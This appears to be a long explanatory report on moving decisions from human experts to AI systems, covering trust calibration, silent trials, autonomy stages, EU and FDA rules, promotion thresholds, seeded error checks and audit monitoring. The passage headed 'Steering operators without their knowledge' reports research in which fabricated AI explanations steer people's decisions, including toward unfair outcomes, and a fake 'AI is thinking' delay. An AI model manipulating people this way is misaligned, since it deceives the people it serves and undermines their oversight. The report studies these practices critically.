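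Because of this quirk in the log, an exam score was enough to trigger advice to trust the chatbot more on a legal task it hadn't yet attempted. The chatbot's message for under-trust was, "You can rely on it to improve efficiency."

The thresholds caused further trouble. The researchers chose 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the software would react soonest where mistakes were most serious. At those settings it labelled 103 of the 144 steps, or 71.5%, as over-trust or under-trust. The legal sessions had the fewest such labels, at 64.0%, because their gaps happened to be smaller. Recalculating the same log with other thresholds changes the picture completely:

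| Threshold | Steps labelled over-trust or under-trust |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94.4% |
| 0.06 | 79.2% |
| 0.08 | 66.7% |
| 0.15 | 49.3% |
| 0.30 | 9.0% |

Timing can also produce an over-trust label. In one legal session, the observer marked an answer as worse before the participant had seen it. *M* fell to 0.492 while *H* stayed at 0.876, and the log recorded its largest case of over-trust in that session. The participant lowered their trust one step later, after reading the answer.

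The adviser's case has the same problem. Suppose she says the system is right about 60% of part-time students, which matches its record. With a threshold of 0.08, the label depends on what the office compares her with:

| Baseline | Her trust | System's accuracy | Gap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 | Under-trust |
| Part-time students | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Well-calibrated |

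Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or giving no label until there is enough evidence. An office that has run a silent trial already has that evidence. A system can also close the gap without correcting someone's trust. When CRiDiT labelled people as over-trusting, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap all six times, because the correction raised *M*. The standard warning to check the output, when it appeared alone, left *H* unchanged on 21 of 26 such steps.

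### Too few cases for each person

Twenty part-time students is a small sample. Suppose the adviser and the system disagreed about eight of them, and she was right about seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time. For most advisers and most kinds of student, there would be even less evidence.

The office can supplement the adviser's record with other data, as it would for the system's own track record. If she is right about 80% of students in general, and that average counts as 20 cases, the estimate of her accuracy for part-time students falls from 90% (18 of 20) to (18 + 16)/40, or 85%. Akash and colleagues went further and fitted a single model of how trust changes to everyone's data, so the software had to estimate only each person's current state. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it can also hide an adviser's unusual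 skill, which is the reason to model her.

The system can intervene less when its model of the adviser is less certain. If the model is wrong, asking her to judge Amira's case first wastes a minute. Hiding the system's recommendation requires much stronger evidence, because Amira could miss out on a call she needs.

Adaptation can also keep the office from learning whether she has improved. If the software always shows her the recommendation first for full-time students, because she seems weaker there, the office stops collecting her unaided judgments about them. She could then improve a great deal without the estimate changing. Having her judge a random share of cases before she sees the recommendation, whatever the model estimates, would prevent this.

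### Steering operators without their knowledge

Software that can predict how someone will respond to a display can also choose the display that produces a desired response. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed how easily this can be done. For each of four tasks, they trained a model on data from 42 to 80 people to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendation and explanation. The models predicted people's decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time.

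The researchers then generated false explanations. They started with random numbers for how much each factor had contributed and adjusted them until the model predicted the decision they wanted. The only constraint was that the explanation had to support the AI's recommendation. Explanations meant to help raised people's accuracy significantly in three of the four tasks. Explanations meant to harm made people's judgments of income less fair to women and their predictions of reoffending less fair to Black defendants. People rated both kinds as no less transparent or useful than real explanations.

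The helpful version is the harder case because the decisions did improve. But if an adviser read such an explanation of why Amira needed a call, the reasons would be invented. She couldn't use them to find a mistake in the system, and she would be answerable for a decision that somebody else had engineered. Srinivasan and Thomason tried a milder deception when trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds although the AI was doing no extra thinking. It didn't help, but an honest ten-second pause for people with high trust did reduce overreliance.

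Ma and colleagues make a serious argument for keeping some adaptation in the background. Their estimates of a person's chance of being right are imprecise, and a displayed percentage can look more certain than it is. Some people lost confidence when they saw that their estimated chance was low, and one wrote, "I began to question my capability". Changing the order in which the screen presents information avoids this. The office can still tell advisers that the order varies and why, without showing a score on every case.

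A reasonable limit would let the software change the order and prominence of true information but never its content, though nobody seems to have tested this. After recording her judgment, the adviser could always open anything the software had hidden, and the log would note which version of the screen she saw.

### A performance file on every adviser

An operator model is also a detailed record of an employee's mistakes. Akash and colleagues' version would add how long she took over each decision and an estimate of her workload. Managers could easily use that record for other purposes. The freelancers in Almog's experiment made worse decisions when they knew an evaluator could see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. An adviser who expects the model to be used against her may likewise change how she works to protect her score, which would make the model less accurate as well as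 less fair.

The office can reduce the risk by collecting less data. It can estimate her skill with part-time students from her first judgments and the panel's rulings, without recording her response times or mood. Like switching rates, the estimates should stay out of performance reviews. Li and Yin's results are also a reason to restrict who can use the data to build models of behaviour. But the office can't honestly promise that the model won't affect her job, because a handover uses these estimates to decide which students she will stop seeing.

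For that reason she should be able to see the model and challenge it. This is technically simple. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a workplace assistant that estimates each employee's expertise by subject and states that estimate in its answers. Ma and colleagues let people edit the rules that represented them. After editing, the rules predicted 80.7% of later decisions, up from 77.5%. That difference could be chance, but the editing did no apparent harm. But 14 of the participants who saw their estimates doubted that software could judge their ability, so showing a score without the cases behind it may not persuade anyone.

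As with Daniel's profile, the adviser should be able to correct the facts but not overwrite the estimate. Suppose the model rates her at 15 out of 20 on full-time students. She opens the five cases she got wrong and finds that two come from a week when the attendance feed was down, so neither she nor the system had the right figures. The office then removes every case from that week, including any she got right. If those two are the only ones, her record becomes 15 out of 18. The system's record changes too, so the office has to compare the two records again before it takes any full-time students away from her.

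## What stages lie between expert decisions and AI decisions?

The office can move full-time students from the adviser to the system in stages. It can first run the system without showing her its recommendations, then show them to her, then let the system prepare calls and messages for her to approve, and finally let it settle some cases by itself. At any stage, the office can permit much less than the software is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for AI agents, is named for this distinction.

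| Stage | Who decides | What the adviser sees | What the office can still compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Adviser | Only the student's file | Her unaided judgment and the system's, for every student |
| Advice | Adviser | The file and the recommendation | Both judgments, but only where she records hers first |
| Approval of each action | Adviser, who accepts, changes or rejects what the system has prepared | The prepared action and the evidence for it | How often she changes the action; both judgments only where she decides before seeing it |
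| Bounded delegation | The system within set limits, the adviser outside them | Cases outside the limits and a sample of the rest | Both judgments, for the sample only |

The last three stages resemble levels in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that use AI agents. Nobody seems to have followed an institution through all four stages and measured the results.

### Running the system in silence

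*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while separate researchers ran the model on images from each visit and stored its predictions where the team couldn't see them. The researchers later recorded whether the team had decided to operate.

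The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a held-out fifth of the original data, but only 0.50, no better than chance, on the 523 kidneys in the silent trial. It labelled every kidney in the trial as obstructed, so a hospital that checked only for missed cases would have found none, even though the model was wrong about every unobstructed kidney.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was a change in the format of the image files. Re-saving them in the original format raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model with the new cases and ran a second silent trial, where it scored 0.91. The second figure is fairer because they had used the data from the first trial to find the fault.

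The comparison counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but *The silent trial* acknowledges that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes. The model's score therefore partly measured its agreement with surgeons, which better software wouldn't fix. The student-support office's panel exists to avoid this problem.

A silent trial can also collect independent judgments. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned one for a model that estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will deteriorate. The evaluators would be medical trainees from the unit who weren't responsible for patients while taking part. At the bedside, a trainee would scan a code, assess the child and enter a risk category. The screen would then show the model's estimates over time,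 and the trainee would move the latest one to the level that seemed right and explain why. The trial would run for six months and cover up to 1,200 patients. The paper describes the method and has no results.

The difference between a trainee's two entries would show how far the model had swayed them, without affecting anyone's care. But the protocol measures the model's accuracy against the second entry, which the trainee makes after seeing the model's estimate. Using the first entry would be fairer. The office could do something similar by having advisers judge some of their colleagues' students before and after seeing the recommendations, though they might respond differently when the student was their own.

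Silent trials vary a great deal. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. The trials went by different names and were run silently for different reasons. Most papers reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The papers also included relatively little about how people would work with the software. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

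### What silence hides

Because the adviser never sees the system's output, it can't anchor her judgment or reduce her confidence. It also can't change whom she calls, so it doesn't affect the outcomes the office will use to check the system. The office also learns how many calls the system would generate each week before anyone has to make them.

A silent trial doesn't show what the expert will do with the AI's advice. Suppose the invented results for 200 students came from such a trial, in which she and the system both judged 140 students correctly and disagreed on 50. If she keeps her verdict whenever the system agrees with her, her accuracy with advice depends on how she settles those 50 disagreements. She would be right about 190 students if she settled them all correctly and 140 if she settled them all wrongly, so the trial shows only that her accuracy will be between 70% and 95%.

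Hiding a correct recommendation can also harm a student. If the system detects that a student is in serious trouble and the adviser doesn't, the office has a warning that nobody reads. It should decide beforehand which warnings to reveal, send them to someone other than the student's adviser, and mark those cases in the record.

### From advice to approval

Most of the experiments described so far concern advice, where the adviser reads the recommendation, decides, and then does the work herself. At the approval stage, the software has already booked Amira's call for Thursday and drafted a message telling her about it, and the adviser presses a button to approve both. To disagree, she has to rewrite the message or cancel the booking. She has the same formal power as before, but saying no now takes more effort.

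The office can easily measure her correction rate, the share of prepared actions that she changes or rejects. A rate of 2% could mean that the system is excellent or that she has stopped reading what it prepares. To find out which, the office needs her independent judgment on some students, so she should sometimes record her decision before the software shows her what it has prepared.

Approval must also be explicit, informed and specific to the case, as Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. A button that approved forty decisions at once wouldn't meet that requirement.

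### When the system acts within limits

In bounded delegation, people approve a rule in advance instead of approving each action. Institutions already delegate much of their work this way, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out. It defines a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that a system may take alone:

*D* = { *a* : *s*(*a*) and *e*(*a*) and *p*(*a*) and *i*(*a*) }.

An action *a* is inside the envelope only if it meets semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions. For an automatic "no call", the office might require that:

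- the system has correctly understood which decision it is making (*s*);
- the attendance and login data are up to date (*e*);
- an adviser has spoken to the student this term (*p*);
- the office has authorized automatic "no call" decisions for this kind of student (*i*).

Inside the envelope the system acts, and at the edge it asks. Outside, it passes the case on or does nothing.

Software often has to infer whether a condition holds, for example by reading an adviser's notes. If each of the four conditions is 95% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. For a 95% chance that all four hold, each would need to be almost 99% likely. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes requiring more confidence for more serious actions.

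A hospital could set an AI's level of autonomy patient by patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI act alone on some cases and support clinicians on others.

Once the system acts alone, most of its decisions are no longer compared with an expert's. Suppose it decides in one term that 900 students don't need a call, and an adviser judges a random 45 of those cases without seeing its decision. If 18 of the 900 did need a call, there is about a 40% chance that her sample includes none of them.

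Her overall record also can no longer be compared with her earlier one. Suppose she is right about 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and half her cases are easy, so she is right 80% of the time. After the system takes over the easy half, her accuracy falls to 65%, although her judgment is as good as before. A manager who looked only at her overall accuracy might conclude that she was getting worse and hand even more decisions to the system.

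### Two published schemes

Liu and Liu's paper, published in November 2026, describes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, proposed three in April. The levels correspond only roughly:

| What the system may do | Liu and Liu | Zabolotnii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inform or alert | A0: informational support | Level 1: monitoring and alerting |
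| Recommend | A1: advisory decision support | Level 2: validated recommendation support |
| Act after approval | A2: human-confirmed execution | No separate level |
| Act within limits | A3: bounded delegated action | Level 3: limited direct operational participation |
| Manage care and adapt | A4: adaptive autonomous management | Not included |

Liu and Liu emphasize two boundaries. At the *action-enablement boundary*, between A1 and A2, the software starts preparing actions that it can carry out, such as a medication order, but a person must authorize each one. At the *delegation boundary*, between A2 and A3, it starts carrying out actions without anyone authorizing each one at the time. In the office, the software crosses the action-enablement boundary when it prepares a booking for Amira's call that the adviser must confirm, and the delegation boundary when it books the call without asking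 her.

Zabolotnii and colleagues describe a design in which a core of fixed clinical rules produces the main outputs and an AI assistant checks them against the patient's circumstances. At Level 1, the assistant can only flag discrepancies. At Level 2, it can propose alternatives and help prepare messages, but people review everything it produces. At Level 3, it can take part directly in a few clearly defined uses, still under supervision. Because the assistant is checking other software, Level 1 doesn't produce a comparison with expert judgment unless the hospital also records what its clinicians would have decided.

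The five-level scheme is more useful for a handover because it separates recommending an action from preparing one. Under the three-level scheme, an assistant could go from drafting work for review to acting directly in a single promotion. The three-level paper is more specific about what to measure. Its metrics include the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, the reviewer's time per case and the share of the system's actions that stay within its permissions. A perfect score on permissions wouldn't show that the actions were right, since a permitted action can still be a bad decision.

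Both schemes require evidence to justify each increase in authority. Liu and Liu want an institution to write an "autonomy safety case" that links the system's authority to evidence from the place where it will work, and to record the system's permissions and operating conditions. Zabolotnii and colleagues require "confirmed reliability" for Level 2 and convincing evidence of safe, stable behaviour for Level 3, but set no thresholds for either.

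Neither scheme has been tested in a trial that measured patient outcomes. Liu and Liu apply theirs to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and call for independent research into whether different people would classify the same system the same way. The three people who wrote the April paper present their metrics as a starting point for testing, and at least two of them work at a company, healthPrecision.

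### A stage for each type of decision

A single stage for the whole student-support system would be too cautious for some decisions and reckless for others. The office might divide them like this:

| Decision about Daniel | Possible stage | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remind him of a fee deadline | Bounded delegation | He gets a message he didn't need |
| Book a call with him | Approval of each action | An adviser loses ten minutes and learns of the mistake on the phone |
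| Leave him uncalled | Advice | Nobody may notice until he has left |
| Suggest that he take a year out | Silent trial | He could lose a year |

Liu and Liu assign a level to each task-action pair in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for one purpose and A3 for another. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also allows autonomy to vary within a single system.

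Autonomy on its own is a poor guide to risk. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classified 557 "skills" for AI agents by how independently they act and how much they affect clinical decisions. Of the 244 skills at the middle of its five autonomy levels, 87 had no clinical impact, 110 could influence a decision and 20 could drive one. An institution that approved every skill at that level would therefore approve some that can drive clinical decisions along with some that have no clinical impact.

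*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives a procedure for setting the stages. An institution divides its work into tasks and gives each a provisional tier, based on its clinical risk and urgency, how easily someone can check the AI output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. The institution then requires closer review where, for example, the harm could be severe or irreversible. Finally, it names who may act on the output and who must supervise. Some tasks stay entirely with physicians.

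In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a system must be competent, but that its authority should be limited according to how easily people can recover from its likely failures. They ask whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or make up for it, and whether the harm is limited. They write about AI that controls physical equipment, such as machines that reposition patients, but the questions also suit a student-support office, where an unnecessary call is discovered within minutes but a wrong decision not to call can go unnoticed for a whole term.

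If most students don't need a call, automating "no call" decisions would save advisers the most reading. The office would therefore most like to hand over these decisions, even though it is least likely to notice when they fail. It could reasonably start with full-time students, for whom the system has a strong record, while advisers keep judging a random sample.

Permissions can also combine to give a system more influence than anyone intended. *AI-GRACE* therefore requires an organization to consider a system's actions together, including their sequence and total effect. Suppose the system may only recommend, but it also sorts the files, and the adviser has time for only the first forty. No student ranked below fortieth gets a call, although no person decided that and the system has no formal authority to decide anything. Placing a few low-ranked students at random among her calls would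 at least let the office see whom the sorting was missing.

### Reasons to stop early

An institution does not have to go through every stage. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. *AI-GRACE* allows an organization to authorize less autonomy than it could technically support, and the dentistry framework warns against treating more autonomy as better clinical design.

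Stopping the handover at human approval can still save a lot of work. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) imagines an AI that, somewhat like a junior doctor, prepares routine, low-risk work for a clinician to review. The clinician would spend less time on repetitive digital work, and the design adds deliberate pauses before high-risk steps. This is an opinion article, so the time savings remain to be shown. In the student-support office, gathering the evidence and drafting the message might take most of an adviser's time. If so, letting the system also make the final decision would save little more.

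An early stage also preserves more expert judgments to compare with the AI's recommendations. If the office expects frequent software updates or a very different intake of students next year, the judgments it would lose by delegating could be worth more than the time saved.

But stopping early can also lead to worse decisions. Among the 200 invented students, leaving every final decision to the adviser produced 14 fewer correct decisions than giving the final say to whichever of the adviser or the AI had the better record on that kind of student. An office that stops early should have a reason specific to the decision, such as mistakes that are hard to notice or facts that only an adviser can learn.

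### What the law requires of the human

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most directly relevant to delegation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Automatically cancelling Daniel's place at the university would almost certainly be significant enough to count, though missing a support call may not be.

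Article 22 can still apply to a decision when an adviser stands between the system and the student. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A university whose advisers nearly always followed the risk score could face a similar argument.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A draft compromise among member states removed the change, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the package's AI and data-protection parts had "diverged sharply" by June 2026, with a provisional agreement on the AI part. An institution should check the current wording of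 Article 22 before it automates a significant decision.

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it leaves room for delegating decisions within limits. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement and border control are exempt from this requirement.

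As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that includes Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

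The student-support office might not be covered even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as high-risk AI in education that may determine someone's access to education or the course of their career, such as exam scoring. A system that only suggests phone calls seems less likely to qualify than one that decides who may continue a course, so coverage also depends on the type of decision.

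Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of that tendency. The skin-lesion experiment also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since telling people about an AI's weakness beforehand did little to change how far they trusted it on individual cases. An adviser who knows about automation bias may still approve recommendations too readily when the caseload is heavy and the interface makes approval easy.

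The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support interprets a test that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that makes recommendations to health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. The test suits the advice stage, where a clinician can look at the evidence before deciding. Software that acts without a clinician's review would be unlikely to meet it, so the FDA could regulate that software as a device.

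FDA authorization doesn't establish that a tool improves care. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 authorized AI devices, of which only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. A hospital that buys one of the others has good reason to run it in silent mode first.

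## When should the AI's authority be widened or withdrawn?

Suppose the student-support system drafts fee reminders, and an adviser approves or corrects each one before it goes out. After a term, the office has to decide whether the system may send reminders without approval, and what would lead the office to withdraw that permission. Frameworks that describe the stages of a handover often don't specify how a system moves between them. For example, *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an AI agent's skills one of four trust levels and bars agents from editing those levels, but doesn't specify how results should change them.

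### A rule for promotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule precise enough to test on paper. They write for a company, Pheo Inc, and describe their own design. Their rule applies to one skill at a time, such as drafting fee reminders. The software divides the system's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate for each window. The system moves up a tier only if:

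- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- its correction rate is no higher than a set threshold;
- enough of its outputs reach an acceptable quality score, where a validated score exists;
- a person has recorded their approval.

The system automatically drops a tier if its correction rate rises above a separate limit, or if it becomes too uncertain because it is receiving unfamiliar kinds of cases. To regain the tier, it must meet all the conditions again and get a new approval. Weber and Taneja don't recommend a window size or a threshold.

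The pilot did not test this rule. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on how a particular professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the software switched to another way of producing answers. No person had corrected the answers before they were scored, so the scores can't show whether the rule promotes the right systems.

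Three invented systems show how the rule would behave with a threshold of 5%, assuming that a person is willing to approve each promotion:

| System | Correction rate three windows ago | Correction rate now | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make many mistakes | 10% | 4% | Yes |
| Steady | 2% | 2% | No |
| Never needs correcting | 0% | 0% | No |

A system that never needs correcting can't lower its correction rate, so it gains no authority, while a worse system that improves does. A system with a steady, nonzero correction rate might eventually pass by luck. If its true correction rate is 2%, a window of 100 outputs has about a 40% chance of containing fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier. Over three such checks, the chance of passing at least once is about 78%, although the system hasn't changed.

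An office mainly needs to know whether the system is good enough now, though requiring improvement makes some sense for a system that is still learning from its corrections. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes AI agents that fix network faults, instead requires performance to stay above set thresholds for a minimum period, a condition the faultless system would meet.

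A system can also pass the threshold by luck if the windows are small. Suppose reviewers correct 8% of a system's outputs in the long run, and the office requires 4% or less in a window of 50. The system has about a 23% chance of passing in any one window, and about a 64% chance of passing in at least one of four. The office should decide in advance how many cases it will count, then judge them all together.

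### What a low correction rate means

A correction rate depends on what the reviewer thinks needs correcting. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes written by three AI products that listen to medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged problem ranged from 28% to 97%, depending only on how strict the review standard was. An office that sets a 5% threshold therefore needs a written definition of an error that stays the same throughout. Otherwise, the AI's promotion could depend on how much a new adviser likes to rephrase things.

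Weber and Taneja recommend that the office run seeded checks, placing drafts with known errors among the real ones, to find out whether a low rate comes from good work or an inattentive reviewer.

Suppose an adviser corrects 40 of 1,000 real drafts, or 4%. The office has also slipped in 20 drafts with known errors, and she catches 10 of them. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the 40 she corrected are half of the total, so the true error rate is about 0.04/0.5 = 8%. The other 40 faulty messages have gone out to students, and all 80 would go out if the system sent messages without her approval.

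This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- *The seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.* If they are easier, the true error rate is above 8%.
- *Every correction fixes a real error.* If ten of the 40 only changed the wording, the estimate falls to 0.03/0.5 = 6%.
- *The adviser reads seeded drafts as she reads any other.* If she can recognize them, her score shows only how she behaves during a test.

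Twenty seeded drafts also give only a rough estimate of her catch rate. Catching 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 30% to 70%, which puts the error rate between about 6% and 13%. If she caught 50 out of 100, the error rate range would narrow to about 7% to 10%.

Researchers use the same method to test software that checks scientific papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used 90 mistakes inserted into 15 papers to estimate what share of real mistakes its AI checker would find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. As Litvak points out, it is unknown how closely the planted errors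 resemble those in real papers.

Those reviewers were AI systems, but omissions may be a problem for human reviewers too. A wrong date in a fee reminder is easy to seed and fairly easy to notice, but a reminder that leaves out the hardship fund may look normal. If the office seeded only wrong dates, it could greatly overestimate how many real errors its advisers catch. It could make the seeded errors more realistic by copying mistakes that students or the panel have found.

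Seeding too many errors could also change how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing company figures, some with one seeded mistake. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common. An adviser who keeps finding seeded errors might likewise become more careful than usual, which would help the students but overstate her normal catch rate.

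The same experiment shows that a catch rate can depend heavily on the time allowed for checking. The reviewer caught about a third of the seeded mistakes when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it had nine lookups. An adviser who misses half the seeded errors may therefore need fewer drafts to review rather than more training.

The office should tell advisers that it uses seeded checks, but not which drafts are seeded. If an adviser approves a seeded message, the software must stop it from reaching the student.

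### How many cases a threshold needs

Suppose the office has checked 100 of the system's decisions and found no serious errors. A system that makes serious errors 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence. That is about 3% for 100 cases and 1% for 300.

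| Serious error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none has a serious error | Cases needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | About 100 | About 160 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle, that the software stays the same, and that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, 300 cases with no detected serious errors rule out only rates above about 2%, rather than above 1%.

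Measuring common errors also takes a large sample if the error rate is close to the threshold. Four corrections in 100 drafts are compatible with a true correction rate of about 2% to 10%. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the office would need well over 1,000 drafts to be confident that the true rate was below 5%. A small office could wait years for that many cases of one kind. It can use a looser threshold for decisions that are easy to reverse, or keep requiring approval for each action.

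Evidence from one kind of case may not justify giving the AI authority over another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that evidence of good analysis doesn't establish that a system can safely act alone, and that results from a test environment may not apply elsewhere. A thousand good fee reminders wouldn't show that the system can tell a student how to appeal against losing their place. Even for fee reminders, a record from the autumn might not cover the questions students ask when the final payment is due.

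### Rare and grave errors

A correction rate counts every error equally. Suppose advisers correct 40 of 1,000 messages for small mistakes, and one more because it gave a student the wrong deadline for an appeal. The correction rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.1%, although that message could have left the student without a degree. The office needs a separate count of serious errors, with its own limit.

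The office also can't rely on random cases to show how the system handles rare emergencies. If one student in 500 writes a message that suggests they are in danger, a random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of containing no such message. The system could have a perfect record on that sample without being tested on the situation that matters most. Instead, the office could collect messages from past emergencies, write new ones with help from specialists, and run the system on all of them.

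*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows for stress tests of this kind and for requiring no critical violations before promotion. Both are sensible, but a system with a clean record can still be too risky. At 9,000 decisions a year, a grave error rate of 0.1% means about nine students harmed, and ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 cases without a grave error. For the gravest errors, it is safer to send every possible emergency to an adviser, however good the system's record is. The system would then need to recognize possible emergencies, so the tests should mainly check for ones it misses.

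### Checking decisions after the handover

Once the system sends messages or settles cases by itself, the office no longer has routine corrections to count. It can still compare the system's decisions with advisers' judgment by running *blind audits*, where advisers judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the system decided. Ideally, these cases would be mixed into an adviser's ordinary work so she wouldn't know which were audits. A senior colleague could then rule on each disagreement, and on some of the agreements, within a few days instead of at the end of term.

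The office can audit risky cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the error rate. Suppose the software marks 100 of 1,000 cases as unusual. The office audits 50 of those and finds five errors, then audits 45 of the other 900 and finds one. Without a correction, the error rate would be six in 95, or 6.3%. But each audited unusual case represents two cases and each audited ordinary case represents 20, so the best estimate is 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30 errors in 1,000 cases, or 3%.

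Software can help choose which cases to examine. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, monitored a commercial AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Hospitals usually can't see inside such products, so the Stanford team trained five other models to do the same task and counted how many agreed with the AI on each scan. Here are the results for 2,919 scans:

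| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The AI was right about 80% of all scans. When all five models agreed with it, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 65% when at least one disagreed, so agreement is a useful guide to which scans need a closer look.

In Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, the method failed to detect 138 of the AI's 592 errors. The article emphasizes that this is only 4% of cases, but a hospital that reviewed only the scans on which the models disagreed would miss 23% of the errors. Most of the 138 scans had very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it, which misled all six models.

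Flagging cases for review also creates false alarms. When the AI reported no bleeding, flagging was clearly worthwhile where 30% of patients had a bleed, as in Stanford's emergency department. It raised accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, while 1.1% of cases were false alarms. Where only 5% of patients had a bleed, the relative gain was 0.41% and 1.4% of cases were false alarms. These gains assume that radiologists would correct the errors in the flagged scans, which the study didn't test.

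The student-support office could train several models on past panel rulings and compare them with its system. But models trained on the same records would share the system's blind spots, so the office would still need to audit some cases where they all agreed.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring and suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide it. Several developers of the Stanford method wrote the brief, so they aren't neutral about the solution, but the lack of monitoring is a problem whether or not their method is the right way to fix it.

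### Sudden failures and slow decline

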